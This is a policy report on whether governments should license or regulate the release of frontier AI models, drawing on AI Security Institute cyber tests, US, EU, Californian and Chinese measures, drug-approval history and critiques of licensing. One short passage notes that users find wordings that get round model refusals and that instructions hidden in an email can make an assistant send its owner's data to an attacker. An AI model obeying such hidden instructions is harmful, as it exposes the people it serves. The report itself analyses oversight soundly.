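# Rules or licences for releasing general-purpose AI, and the case against permission regimes

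## What separates a rule from a permission

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on a very large body of data, that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding, translating and analysing images. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models, sell access to them, and have mostly decided for themselves when to release a new one. Since 2023 legislators, officials and researchers have argued over whether a government should have a say in that decision, largely because the skills that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist could also help someone break into a company's network or build a weapon.

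A government can regulate general-purpose AI by setting rules or by requiring permission. A rule is a duty that binds everyone who meets its terms, and the government can punish those who break it. Under a permission requirement, no developer may release a model, or no customer may use one, until an authority agrees. People use the words "licensing", "testing" and "access" for both approaches, which causes some of the disagreement.

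### Frontier models and their release

The models at issue are frontier models, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This definition is relative, so an unchanged model can stop qualifying when better ones arrive. A statute needs something that a developer can check in advance, so lawmakers use proxies. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a state law on frontier developers, counts a model as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A US presidential order of June 2026 instead provides for a classified threshold of cyber skill, so a model could meet one threshold but not the other.

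Release is a matter of degree. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks access down into what the developer shares, what the recipient may do with it, and who the recipient is. Access to a new model can widen in stages. The developer's own staff use it first, and then a few selected partners, such as security firms or banks, may get it. Then the company opens a paid interface, through which customers send requests to a model that stays under the company's control. Some developers publish the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

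A developer can close an interface the same day it opens it, but as Kembery and colleagues point out, copies of published weights spread worldwide and cannot be retracted. The developer also loses sight of who is using them and for what. A law about release may not cover internal use. Under California's statute, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a developer has not deployed a model that only its own staff use. The statute covers internal use separately, by requiring large developers to regularly send a state office summaries of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk it poses.

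### What a government tester can learn beforehand

A government laboratory can test a model before outsiders get it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results of such a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In the spring of 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's model on two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". It succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

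The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system. Test results also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that, about a month later, a newer version of the model took over the same network in six of ten attempts. It also solved a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in three of ten attempts. An official who had cleared the first version would have cleared a weaker model than the one the company had a few weeks later.

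The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do.

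"Access" can mean the government's access to a model for testing or the public's access to it. Testing access lets officials learn more about the model, while control over public access lets them decide who else may have it. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the word both ways in consecutive paragraphs, once for the government's early access and once for that of the "trusted partners" whom officials help to choose. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order as part of a shift that takes the question of who may use these models out of open politics.

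### What a law targets, and how it acts

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes designing regulation, to a first approximation, as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations. Regulators can choose from at least four targets for those obligations.

A law can target uses, models, developers or users. The European Union targets a use by banning systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* objects that any chatbot with a camera can now do this, and that a person may lawfully do the same by looking at a face. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* targets models by requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, whatever customers later do with them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI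 Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends targeting developers, through duties that attach to a company because of its size or spending. The US government targeted users in June 2026, when it barred all non-US nationals from two Anthropic models. The ban included foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Officials then let Anthropic share one of the models, Mythos, with about 100 American firms and institutions, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*.

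A rule and a permission differ in what happens if the authority does nothing. Under a rule, the developer can release the model. It reads the published duty, does what it thinks the duty demands, and faces a penalty later if it got that wrong. Under a permission regime, it cannot release the model until the authority approves. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the second arrangement approval regulation and consider requiring approval for training a model, publishing its weights and opening an interface to it. Their precedents are American licensing of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. A drug company, for example, cannot start selling a medicine just because the regulator has failed to reply.

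Regulatory theorists use "rule-based" in another sense, to mean that duties are specific. Schuett and colleagues, for example, contrast specific rules (run this evaluation by that protocol) with broad principles (systems should be safe). In this report, a vague duty that a court enforces after a breach is still a rule, and a licence is still a permission even if it depends on a precise checklist.

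China comes closest to routinely requiring consent, though observers disagree about how close. A generative AI service that can shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* cites Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register their assessments with a local office, and Matt Sheehan, who finds that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. Digital Policy Alert (2026) counts 796 services that had completed the filing by the end of February 2026, but this count doesn't show which reading is right because it leaves out any firm that applied and never heard back. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes a narrower Chinese requirement, under which AI companion services above thresholds such as one million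 registered users must undergo assessments, and app stores check compliance before listing a service.

| Target | Published rule, enforced after a breach | Consent needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools | Chinese security assessment of large AI companion services (borderline) |
| Models | EU AI Act: duty to evaluate models with systemic risk | Chinese filing and assessment before a public service launches (disputed) |
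| Developers | State of California: large developers must publish a safety framework | — |
| Users | — | US approval of about 100 American organisations to use Mythos |

A licence that the company itself must hold, as a bank must, would fill the gap in the row for developers. Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires one. A fixed age limit for using some kind of chatbot would be a published rule about users.

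A rule can include a power to stop a model and still be a rule. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the provider can put the model on the market first, and the Commission has to act to stop it. A recall comes too late for weights that people have already downloaded. It is harder to notice when a rule turns into a permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which developers at first notify the government of a large training run, later have to submit a risk assessment before it begins, and in time may need the regulator's approval. A developer could submit the same file for the assessment and the approval, but once approval is required, the run can't begin until the regulator responds.

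Testing works the same way. NIST presents CAISI's agreements as a source of voluntary product improvements, and a bad result under them does not block a release. If release has to wait on the result, the test has become a permission, even if it is called something else. The American dispute of summer 2026 is about whether this happened. According to the trade publication Compliance Week, OpenAI confined its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request in late June, then released it broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official denied that the company had needed permission. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that release depended on official consent in practice, though no law required it. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI could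 in fact have gone ahead without that consent, which can't be settled by reading a statute.

### A model ready on 1 March

Suppose a Californian developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue finishes a frontier model on 1 March. The model hacks about as well as Mythos Preview did, taking over a small, undefended network in three tries out of ten. The company wants to sell access to it through an interface that day.

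Under a use-based law alone, the developer can release its model without asking anyone's permission. Suppose a customer uses the model in May to break into a hospital's records. A prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, and a court decides guilt under an ordinary criminal statute on computer intrusion. The defendant gets a trial and the usual appeals. The developer has no part in the case unless some other law makes it liable. Fear of prosecution may have deterred other intruders earlier, but this case reaches court only after the hospital has been harmed.

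Under a duty to publish test results like California's, the company can also release the model on 1 March, provided that it publishes a report on its website by the time of release. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The company can give the model to evaluators in February without triggering the duty, but giving it to ten banks for their own use does trigger it. The company may black out details to protect cybersecurity, and for a model like this it could black out many. No official has to approve the report, and alarming results do not by themselves make the release unlawful. If the company publishes nothing, or makes a materially false statement about the risk, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the company can defend itself in court. For a firm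 at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

California's statute has each large developer write its own framework for managing catastrophic risk and penalises it for departing from that framework, so the company partly sets its own standard. If this company has committed in its framework to certain safeguards before selling a model that can take over networks, releasing the model without them on 1 March breaks the law. The same release may be legal if the company made no such commitment.

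In a voluntary test window like the one in the US order, the company chooses whether to take part. It might, for example, give the government its model on 1 March and, if it uses the full 30 days, pass it to the first trusted partners on 31 March. The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model counts as "covered", using a classified standard, and the company decides everything else. If the testers report on 20 March that the model is more dangerous than the company thought, the company may delay, add safeguards or carry on. There is no appeal because there has been no refusal, and the White House order creates no right enforceable in court. *Who Can Say No? (2026)* argues that voluntary contracts are a weak brake because they bind only those who sign, and a laboratory facing a halt to years of work can withdraw.

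The lack of an appeal matters if an official phones the company and tells it not to release. The company then has no published standard to meet and perhaps no written decision to challenge in court. Largely for this reason, investors and executives who spoke to Axios for *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions. One of them, Mark Pincus, complained of "a moving target". A published standard also has a drawback. Siméon Campos, a start-up founder, told Axios that laboratories could try to game the benchmarks.

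Under a licensing regime, a company that applies on 1 March cannot release its model until an agency approves it. The company must show that the model meets the safety standard in the statute or the agency's regulations. If the statute gives the agency 90 days, the decision is due on 30 May. If silence at that deadline counts as consent, the licence is in effect a long notice period. In a well-drafted scheme, the agency gives reasons for a refusal, and the company can contest them before the agency and then in court.

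Mark and Scher think that such a scheme could survive constitutional challenge in the United States, partly because it would give aggrieved developers procedural protection. But they warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. The British tests lend some support to that worry. In about a month, Mythos went from three complete takeovers in ten attempts to six. Ten attempts is a small sample, but an agency that ruled on 30 May might well be licensing a model that the company had already replaced.

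## 2023–2024: proposals to license frontier models

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jason Matheny told the US Senate's Armed Services Committee that the country needed a licensing regime for AI models. Matheny ran RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government. He argued that the government should be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and should demand guarantees of security before deployment (quoted in Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. His written answers, quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), supported risk assessments before deployment and licensing of the kind "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts".

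In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. A developer would get a licence only if it had programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. A new oversight body could audit applicants. Most of these conditions concern how a company runs itself, so the licence would have resembled a bank's more than the approval of a single drug. Anderljung and colleagues cite polls suggesting that the public liked the idea. In January 2022, 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and 70 per cent did in a later survey.

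### Why act before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* gives the fullest argument for intervening before release. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and some of the companies that a licence would bind, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorse every claim, according to a note in the paper. Most of the AI rules that governments had adopted or proposed by 2023 applied to the setting in which someone uses a model, such as policing or critical infrastructure. The authors argued that such rules reach police forces and power companies but do little about criminals or hostile governments. They feared that a general-purpose model could let such people do things that had previously taken experts, such as making a new biological weapon.

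The first difficulty is that developers don't know in advance what a model will be able to do. As a company adds computing power and data, the model's average error in training falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The paper cites modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and acknowledges that other researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. Nobody can test every task, and users keep finding new skills after release. Asking a model to reason step by step, or connecting it to a search engine, can improve its results without changing the model. The paper concludes that a dangerous model may be deployed if the law doesn't require enough testing first.

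This evidence also implies that approval would catch some dangerous skills and miss others. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of the things a model can do. A government laboratory can't reproduce use on that scale.

Even when a developer knows that its model has a dangerous skill, it may not be able to stop users from using it. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant to send the owner's data to the attacker. Whether an output is harmful often depends on context that neither the developer nor the model has. For example, the same persuasive paragraph might be ordinary advertising or propaganda, depending on which customer uses it.

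The argument for prior approval also rests on the risk that models will be copied. In 2023 it cost tens of millions of dollars to train a leading model and far less to run one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Outside scientists took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure prediction system, and publish their version. Anderljung and colleagues note that these cases may not be typical and that some of the copying was harmless or useful. Still, copying is the strongest part of the argument for prior approval, because a later fine can't undo it.

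### A licence to train as well as to release

Anderljung and colleagues describe three ways to make developers follow safety standards. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, a public authority could punish breaches, or the law could require a licence. They think voluntary schemes will probably not be enough for frontier models. A licence has an advantage over punishment because it applies before release.

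A licence for deployment alone would not cover a model whose weights are stolen before release, or one that a company never releases but uses to develop inventions that it then sells. The paper therefore also considers a licence for development, which could require the company to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a new training run. The United States already has similar requirements in a few fields. A builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

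The decision on deployment would not have to be a plain yes or no. The paper sketches four outcomes:

- If a model is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, even after later improvements, the developer can release it without extra restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer keeps the weights away from high-risk parties and watches the model closely, perhaps for a year.
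- If a model has both dangerous and safe uses, the developer checks customers' identities, limits what they can alter and blocks some applications.
- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer keeps the model off the market, guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

The paper supports licensing only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches seem inadequate. It warns that licensing the models of 2023 could create excessive burdens, and that a badly designed scheme could slow safety research or increase the power of incumbents. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher thanked in the paper for his feedback, published a reply that favoured regulating uses of AI. The paper sets no numerical threshold for severe risk, so a government couldn't use it to decide whether the hacking skill that British testers measured in Mythos Preview in 2026 would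 have justified requiring a licence.

### The gates in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* sets out what an applicant would have to do. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the US Department of Energy and divides a model's life into five phases. The developer would need the agency's approval to move from one phase to the next.

1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much computation it intends to use. A model that will take more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted, enters the process. Most smaller projects drop out here.
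2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model's design and data, sets out a timetable, predicts how well the model will perform at points during training, and shows how it will keep the work safe and the data centre secure. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application.
3. **Training.** Inspectors compare the model's results with the predictions. If it turns out far more capable than the developer forecast, the board can pause the run. Meanwhile the agency writes a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
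4. **Testing.** The developer carries out the experiments. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests and may add its own. If the model passes, the agency issues a document stating where and how the developer may deploy it. Any other deployment is illegal.
5. **After release.** The developer and the agency keep testing the model as people find new ways to use it. The developer reports incidents, and the agency can fine it or withdraw the certificate.

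*Certified Safe* takes most of its scheme from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. The certification basis in aviation is a list of very specific requirements. A two-engine aircraft, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it has reached 400 feet after take-off. Unusual designs get additional conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. The scheme also follows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in giving officials wide powers of inspection and requiring staged testing under their supervision. Clinical trials can take as long as a decade, so *Certified Safe* tries to save time by having officials write the requirements during the months when the model is training.

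Nuclear licensing serves mainly as a warning. *Certified Safe* argues that approval added time and cost to nuclear power and held back innovation, though it notes that American electricity generation as a whole also stagnated. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and leading historian of the FDA, calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a plausible case of an agency captured by its industry. Interviewing him for Conversations with Tyler (*Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation*, 2021), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that new plants had become almost impossible to build. Carpenter replied that scarcity lets existing suppliers charge more. Both men accept that new plants are hard to build, so nuclear power is better evidence about delay than about what approval adds to safety.

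The aviation record looks much better. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial flights caused only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, however, a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people. The figure also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346. Boeing had obtained an exemption from one FAA requirement for that aircraft and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. Flying is also safe because of pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, not only because designs need approval. A strict permission regime can coexist with a large and very safe industry, but the record can't tell us how many lives the permission itself saved.

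An AI agency would also find it harder to decide what to test than aviation regulators did, because they had decades of accidents to learn from. *Certified Safe* rates five of twelve practical challenges as "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on them. Two of the five are writing requirements that cover every important way a model could do harm, and devising experiments that show a model meets each requirement. The other three are secret deployment inside a company, the falling cost of computation, and the risk that delay would make the United States lose its lead.

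### What drug approval shows

The FDA got its power over new drugs after a mass poisoning. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, mainly for children with sore throats, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and gave the FDA a fixed period in which to block it.

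In 1962, Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the time limit on the agency's decision. These changes turned what had been a long notice period into a full permission regime. Birth defects caused by thalidomide in Europe prompted the change, but as Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the FDA had already kept the drug off the American market under the old law.

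Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether patients were better off after 1962. He first counted "new chemical entities", drugs made of a single compound that no one had previously sold. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Something other than the law might have caused the fall, so he used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model of how many new drugs to expect:

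n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year. X measures prescriptions sold and P measures spending on doctors, both about two years earlier, because companies decide what to develop based on market size. N is the number of drugs that companies had already developed, which leaves less room for new ones. Peltzman estimated the constants a, b, c and k from the data. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, some 25 more than companies actually introduced. The United States also introduced fewer new drugs relative to Britain, falling from 1.13 times as many in 1960–61 to 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

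Peltzman estimated that having fewer drugs left patients worse off, because the benefits they lost on effective drugs far exceeded the money they saved on ineffective ones. He estimated that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account in a libertarian magazine, reports his findings that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and that the net loss from preventable sickness and death was $300–400 million a year.

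The evidence that the number of new drugs fell is fairly strong, though the prediction uses only 15 years of data. The estimate of what patients lost is more open to dispute. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a critical comment in the same journal, and an essay in the archive of the libertarian Cato Institute says that policymakers gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception". Peltzman's paper compares the cost of approval with the money saved on drugs that don't work, but it doesn't deal with the law's effects on drug safety. That omission matters especially for AI, because the case for licensing AI is based on preventing disasters.

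The study also does not separate the cost of waiting for permission from the cost of producing evidence. Peltzman blames the cost of complying with the law, and much of that cost came from testing. A published rule requiring the same trials, with penalties for skipping them, would have imposed many of the same costs. Total development costs also rose far more than the doubling that Reason reports. According to a later Cato Institute article, a new drug cost about $24 million to develop by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

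Patients and doctors can't easily tell whether a new drug is safe or effective, so they depend on trials. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that without a regulator, cheap and poor trials would drive out careful and expensive ones. Companies would sell more drugs, but buyers would know less about them. AI developers face a similar temptation to skimp on testing if they can choose their own tests and publish only the flattering results.

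Carpenter's research develops the idea that approval creates trust. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones may avoid both, but approval from a regulator they trust can make them willing to buy. His publication list, *Political Economy of Government Regulation*, includes a 2009 essay with Edward Balleisen and David Moss, titled as a question about how regulation "constitutes" markets. Peltzman had allowed in a footnote that official approval might raise demand for new drugs enough for companies to introduce more of them. They introduced fewer, so by that measure any gain in trust was too small to outweigh the added costs. His count of new drugs doesn't measure whether people became more confident in the ones that did reach them.

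Trust also affects how the regulator behaves. Carpenter's book *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains much of the FDA's history by its concern for its reputation, though the reviewer in *Issues in Science and Technology* ("Drug Kingpin") admired the history more than the explanation. An agency that depends on its reputation has a reason to be slow, because if it approves a drug that kills people, newspapers can name the victims, but few people can identify a patient who died waiting for a drug still under review.

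Congress tried to speed up drug review in 1992. Drug companies would pay fees towards the cost of review, and the FDA would in return decide on ordinary applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six, according to Harvard Magazine. Carpenter told the magazine, in *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that the flaws in drug review came from legislation meant to balance safety against speed, not simply from greedy companies or inept officials. An AI licensing law would need a similar deadline, probably a much shorter one, and officials would have to decide on whatever evidence they had by then.

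Carpenter and Carson Ezell applied this work to AI in a Harvard Kennedy School paper, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* cites at length. They argue that companies that need approval will test more, because a regulator usually wants more proof than a company does, and that companies that expect to apply again have a reason to be honest. But they doubt that this kind of approval suits AI. Drug approval works in what they call "the world of large samples and well-defined risks". The FDA can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who didn't, and it knows which harms to look for, such as heart damage. Nobody can run such a trial on a model's chance of helping to cause an epidemic. They also warn that developers could report false results, that officials may prepare only for the kinds of harm they have already seen, and that there could be more companies than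 the regulator can oversee.

### When a review is worth its cost

The dispute comes down to a comparison. A review before release pays when the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of delay, of wrongly refusing safe models, and of the review itself. In symbols:

p × q × H > m × d + (1 − p) × r × V + C

On the left, p is the chance that a model would cause severe harm if nobody reviewed it, H is the size of that harm, and q is the share of it that the review would prevent. On the right, m is the number of months of delay, d is the loss from each month, r is the chance that the agency wrongly refuses a safe model, V is the resulting loss to society, and C is the cost of the review. To compare a licence with a published rule, q should count only harm that the review would prevent and the rule would not.

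The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a review would prevent half of it. The review is then worth $250 million on average. It delays release by three months, at a cost of $50 million a month, or $150 million. The agency wrongly refuses 2 per cent of safe models, each worth $2 billion, which adds about $40 million. The review itself costs $10 million. The total cost is $200 million, so the net benefit is $50 million. The table changes one number at a time.

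| Invented case (rounded, in $ million) | Harm prevented | Total cost | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 250 | 200 | +50 |
| Chance of severe harm is 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 200 | −150 |
| Chance of severe harm is 1 in 50 | 1,000 | 200 | +800 |
| Review prevents a quarter of the harm | 125 | 200 | −75 |
| Delay lasts six months | 250 | 350 | −100 |
| Agency wrongly refuses 4 per cent of safe models | 250 | 240 | +10 |
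| Review costs twice as much | 250 | 210 | +40 |

The agency's own budget has little effect on the result. Delay matters more, and in the starting case a review that lasts longer than four months costs more than it is worth, but a legislature can limit delay with a deadline. The chance of severe harm has the largest effect, and people disagree about it most. One expert might put it at 1 in 50 and another at 1 in 10,000, which would make the same review worth $1 billion or $5 million. Supporters and opponents of licensing could therefore agree about everything else in the formula and still reach opposite conclusions.

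The next most important unknown is how much harm the review prevents. If testers miss the dangerous skill, or if a thief or a foreign developer releases an equally capable model anyway, q falls towards zero and the delay achieves very little. Better tests would help with both unknowns, so they are worth funding whether or not a government ever requires a licence. *Certified Safe* makes better evaluation one of its three urgent recommendations.

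### Would the agency keep to its remit?

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers by their size or spending, doubts the formula's assumption that an agency set up to prevent catastrophes will stick to that purpose. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he argues that any regulator of models will eventually face pressure to control what people do with them. His example is the Frontier Model Division, an office that California's bill SB 1047 would have created. The office would have received safety certificates from developers but would have had no power to approve models.

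Ball assumes that AI will threaten the income of well-organised groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to political pressure. Suppose the expected catastrophes don't arrive, and the new office has little to do. Meanwhile parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The office has no authority over education, but it oversees the general-purpose models that the parents are using. It can re-examine a developer's safety certificate, decide that the assurances are too weak, and demand documents or encourage a lawsuit. Legislators who are pleased with the result give the office more staff and wider powers the following year.

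Ball supports this prediction about incentives with a hypothetical case, but it is plausible, and it would apply with more force to a licensing agency. The office in his example has to find a fault in the paperwork and persuade a judge, while an agency that issues licences can put pressure on a developer by taking a long time to reply.

A carefully written statute could prevent some of this. It could list the harms the agency may consider, such as mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks, and forbid it to refuse a licence for any other reason. It could set a deadline and let developers appeal to a court. It could also fix the threshold at which a model needs a licence, which would deny the agency a power that the office has in Ball's example. That office can change at will the amount of computation that brings a modified model under its control, and Ball suggests it might use this power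 to reach AI products for schools or law firms.

But a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with the capabilities implied by its threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. A fixed threshold would miss dangerous models that needed less computation, and would catch many small developers as computation got cheaper. *Certified Safe* would therefore let the agency raise or lower the threshold, which is the sort of discretion that worries Ball. Its proposed requirements cover bias and misinformation as well as catastrophes, so the agency would start with a broad remit.

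In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Carpenter calls the general claim that regulation only ever grows "pretty easily falsified". He points out that American governments now control prices much less than before and have loosened some environmental rules. Cowen answers with local limits on building, which keep getting tighter. The FDA's remit did grow, to cover safety in 1938 and effectiveness in 1962, but Congress made both changes by passing new laws. A narrow statute can restrain officials until a later legislature rewrites it.

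A reader who commented on Ball's essay shared his fears but argued that a minimal law now may be safer, because if a scandal comes when there is no agency, politicians will rush through something broader and worse. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 both followed public alarm about a medicine. But in 1962 the United States already had a drug regulator that had kept thalidomide off the market, and Congress still widened its powers.

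## From 2023: the case for regulating uses instead of models

Jeremy Howard published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023 as a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which appeared the same month. The reply began as a red-team review, in which someone attacks a plan to find its weak points. Howard concluded that licensing frontier models could leave society less safe, and that governments should regulate what people do with a model rather than how a company develops it.

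Howard's serious objection to licensing applies only if AI becomes the most powerful technology ever built, which is the same scenario that worries supporters of licensing. If progress in AI stalls, in his view, licensing would be unnecessary and might help some companies capture a fairly valuable market, but society could live with that.

### Howard's premises

The argument runs roughly as follows.

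1. Nobody can build a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can build a computer that is unable to send a blackmail threat.
2. A law that requires models to be safe therefore leaves developers only one way to comply. They must keep the full model to themselves and offer the public a narrow, supervised service.
3. People with the full model can do far more than people with the service. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next model.
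4. If AI becomes powerful enough, nobody who wants money or power can afford to go without the full model. Some will spend about $100 million to train their own, and others will get one by theft, bribery or blackmail. Everyone else is left with the service.
5. Large differences in power have historically led to violence and to the subservience of whole societies.
6. Rules that try to make the models themselves safe could therefore do more harm than good, and governments should regulate uses.

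Few people dispute the first premise. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the same comparison with computers in a 2024 essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024). But the premise is about certainty, and a law can require less than certainty. The law can require good brakes, for example, even though no manufacturer can build a car that is useless as a weapon. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four outcomes for a model after testing, and only the last keeps it off the market altogether.

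The argument therefore depends heavily on its second premise, which is true of some models and not others. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot keep any safeguard in place, because users can retrain the model. If the law requires lasting safeguards, that developer cannot publish the weights. A company that sells access through an interface can add safeguards, watch for abuse and still serve millions of customers. Those customers do not have the weights, but most of them did not have them before the law either.

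The rest of the argument depends on the fourth premise, but that premise can also undermine it. If many people can steal or train a powerful model, a licence won't keep power in a few hands, but if hardly anyone can, the licence does what its supporters want. Howard answers that big companies, governments and organised criminals would have full access while the law-abiding public went without. This is coherent, but it requires theft to be common enough to defeat the licence and rare enough that most people still lack access.

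The cost of training has also changed since 2023. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in 2025, and counted five to ten American firms able to build them. So only a few companies had full access to the best models, even without licensing. Licensing could restrict access further, but Howard's argument doesn't show by how much.

Howard also argued that there was time to wait and learn, citing a forecast of a less than 1 per cent chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. That part of the case has held up badly, since less than three years later Mythos Preview was taking over simulated company networks in British government tests.

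### What he would regulate

Howard's alternative would make people liable for harmful uses and regulate high-risk applications such as medicine. He would also secure the places where a model's advice could lead to physical harm, such as chemical laboratories. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks and audits beforehand.

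His example is a benchtop DNA printer that someone could use to make a dangerous pathogen. He concedes that securing every such printer would be a big job, but argues that it would be smaller and less intrusive than controlling all the world's computers. He adds that an AI system capable of exploiting a weak point should also be able to help defenders find it first. That is plausible, though finding a weak point takes much less time than replacing equipment in thousands of laboratories.

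Anderljung and colleagues judged that rules for particular sectors would likely leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. Howard complains that they based a drastic proposal on the word "likely" without studying the question further. The complaint is fair, but Howard didn't study it either, so neither side shows how much of the danger would remain once laboratories, power stations and water systems were properly protected.

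### Licences nobody can enforce

A month before Howard's essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) made a more practical case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would not apply for a licence. To catch them, a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive each year as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a given standard fell by a factor of 44.

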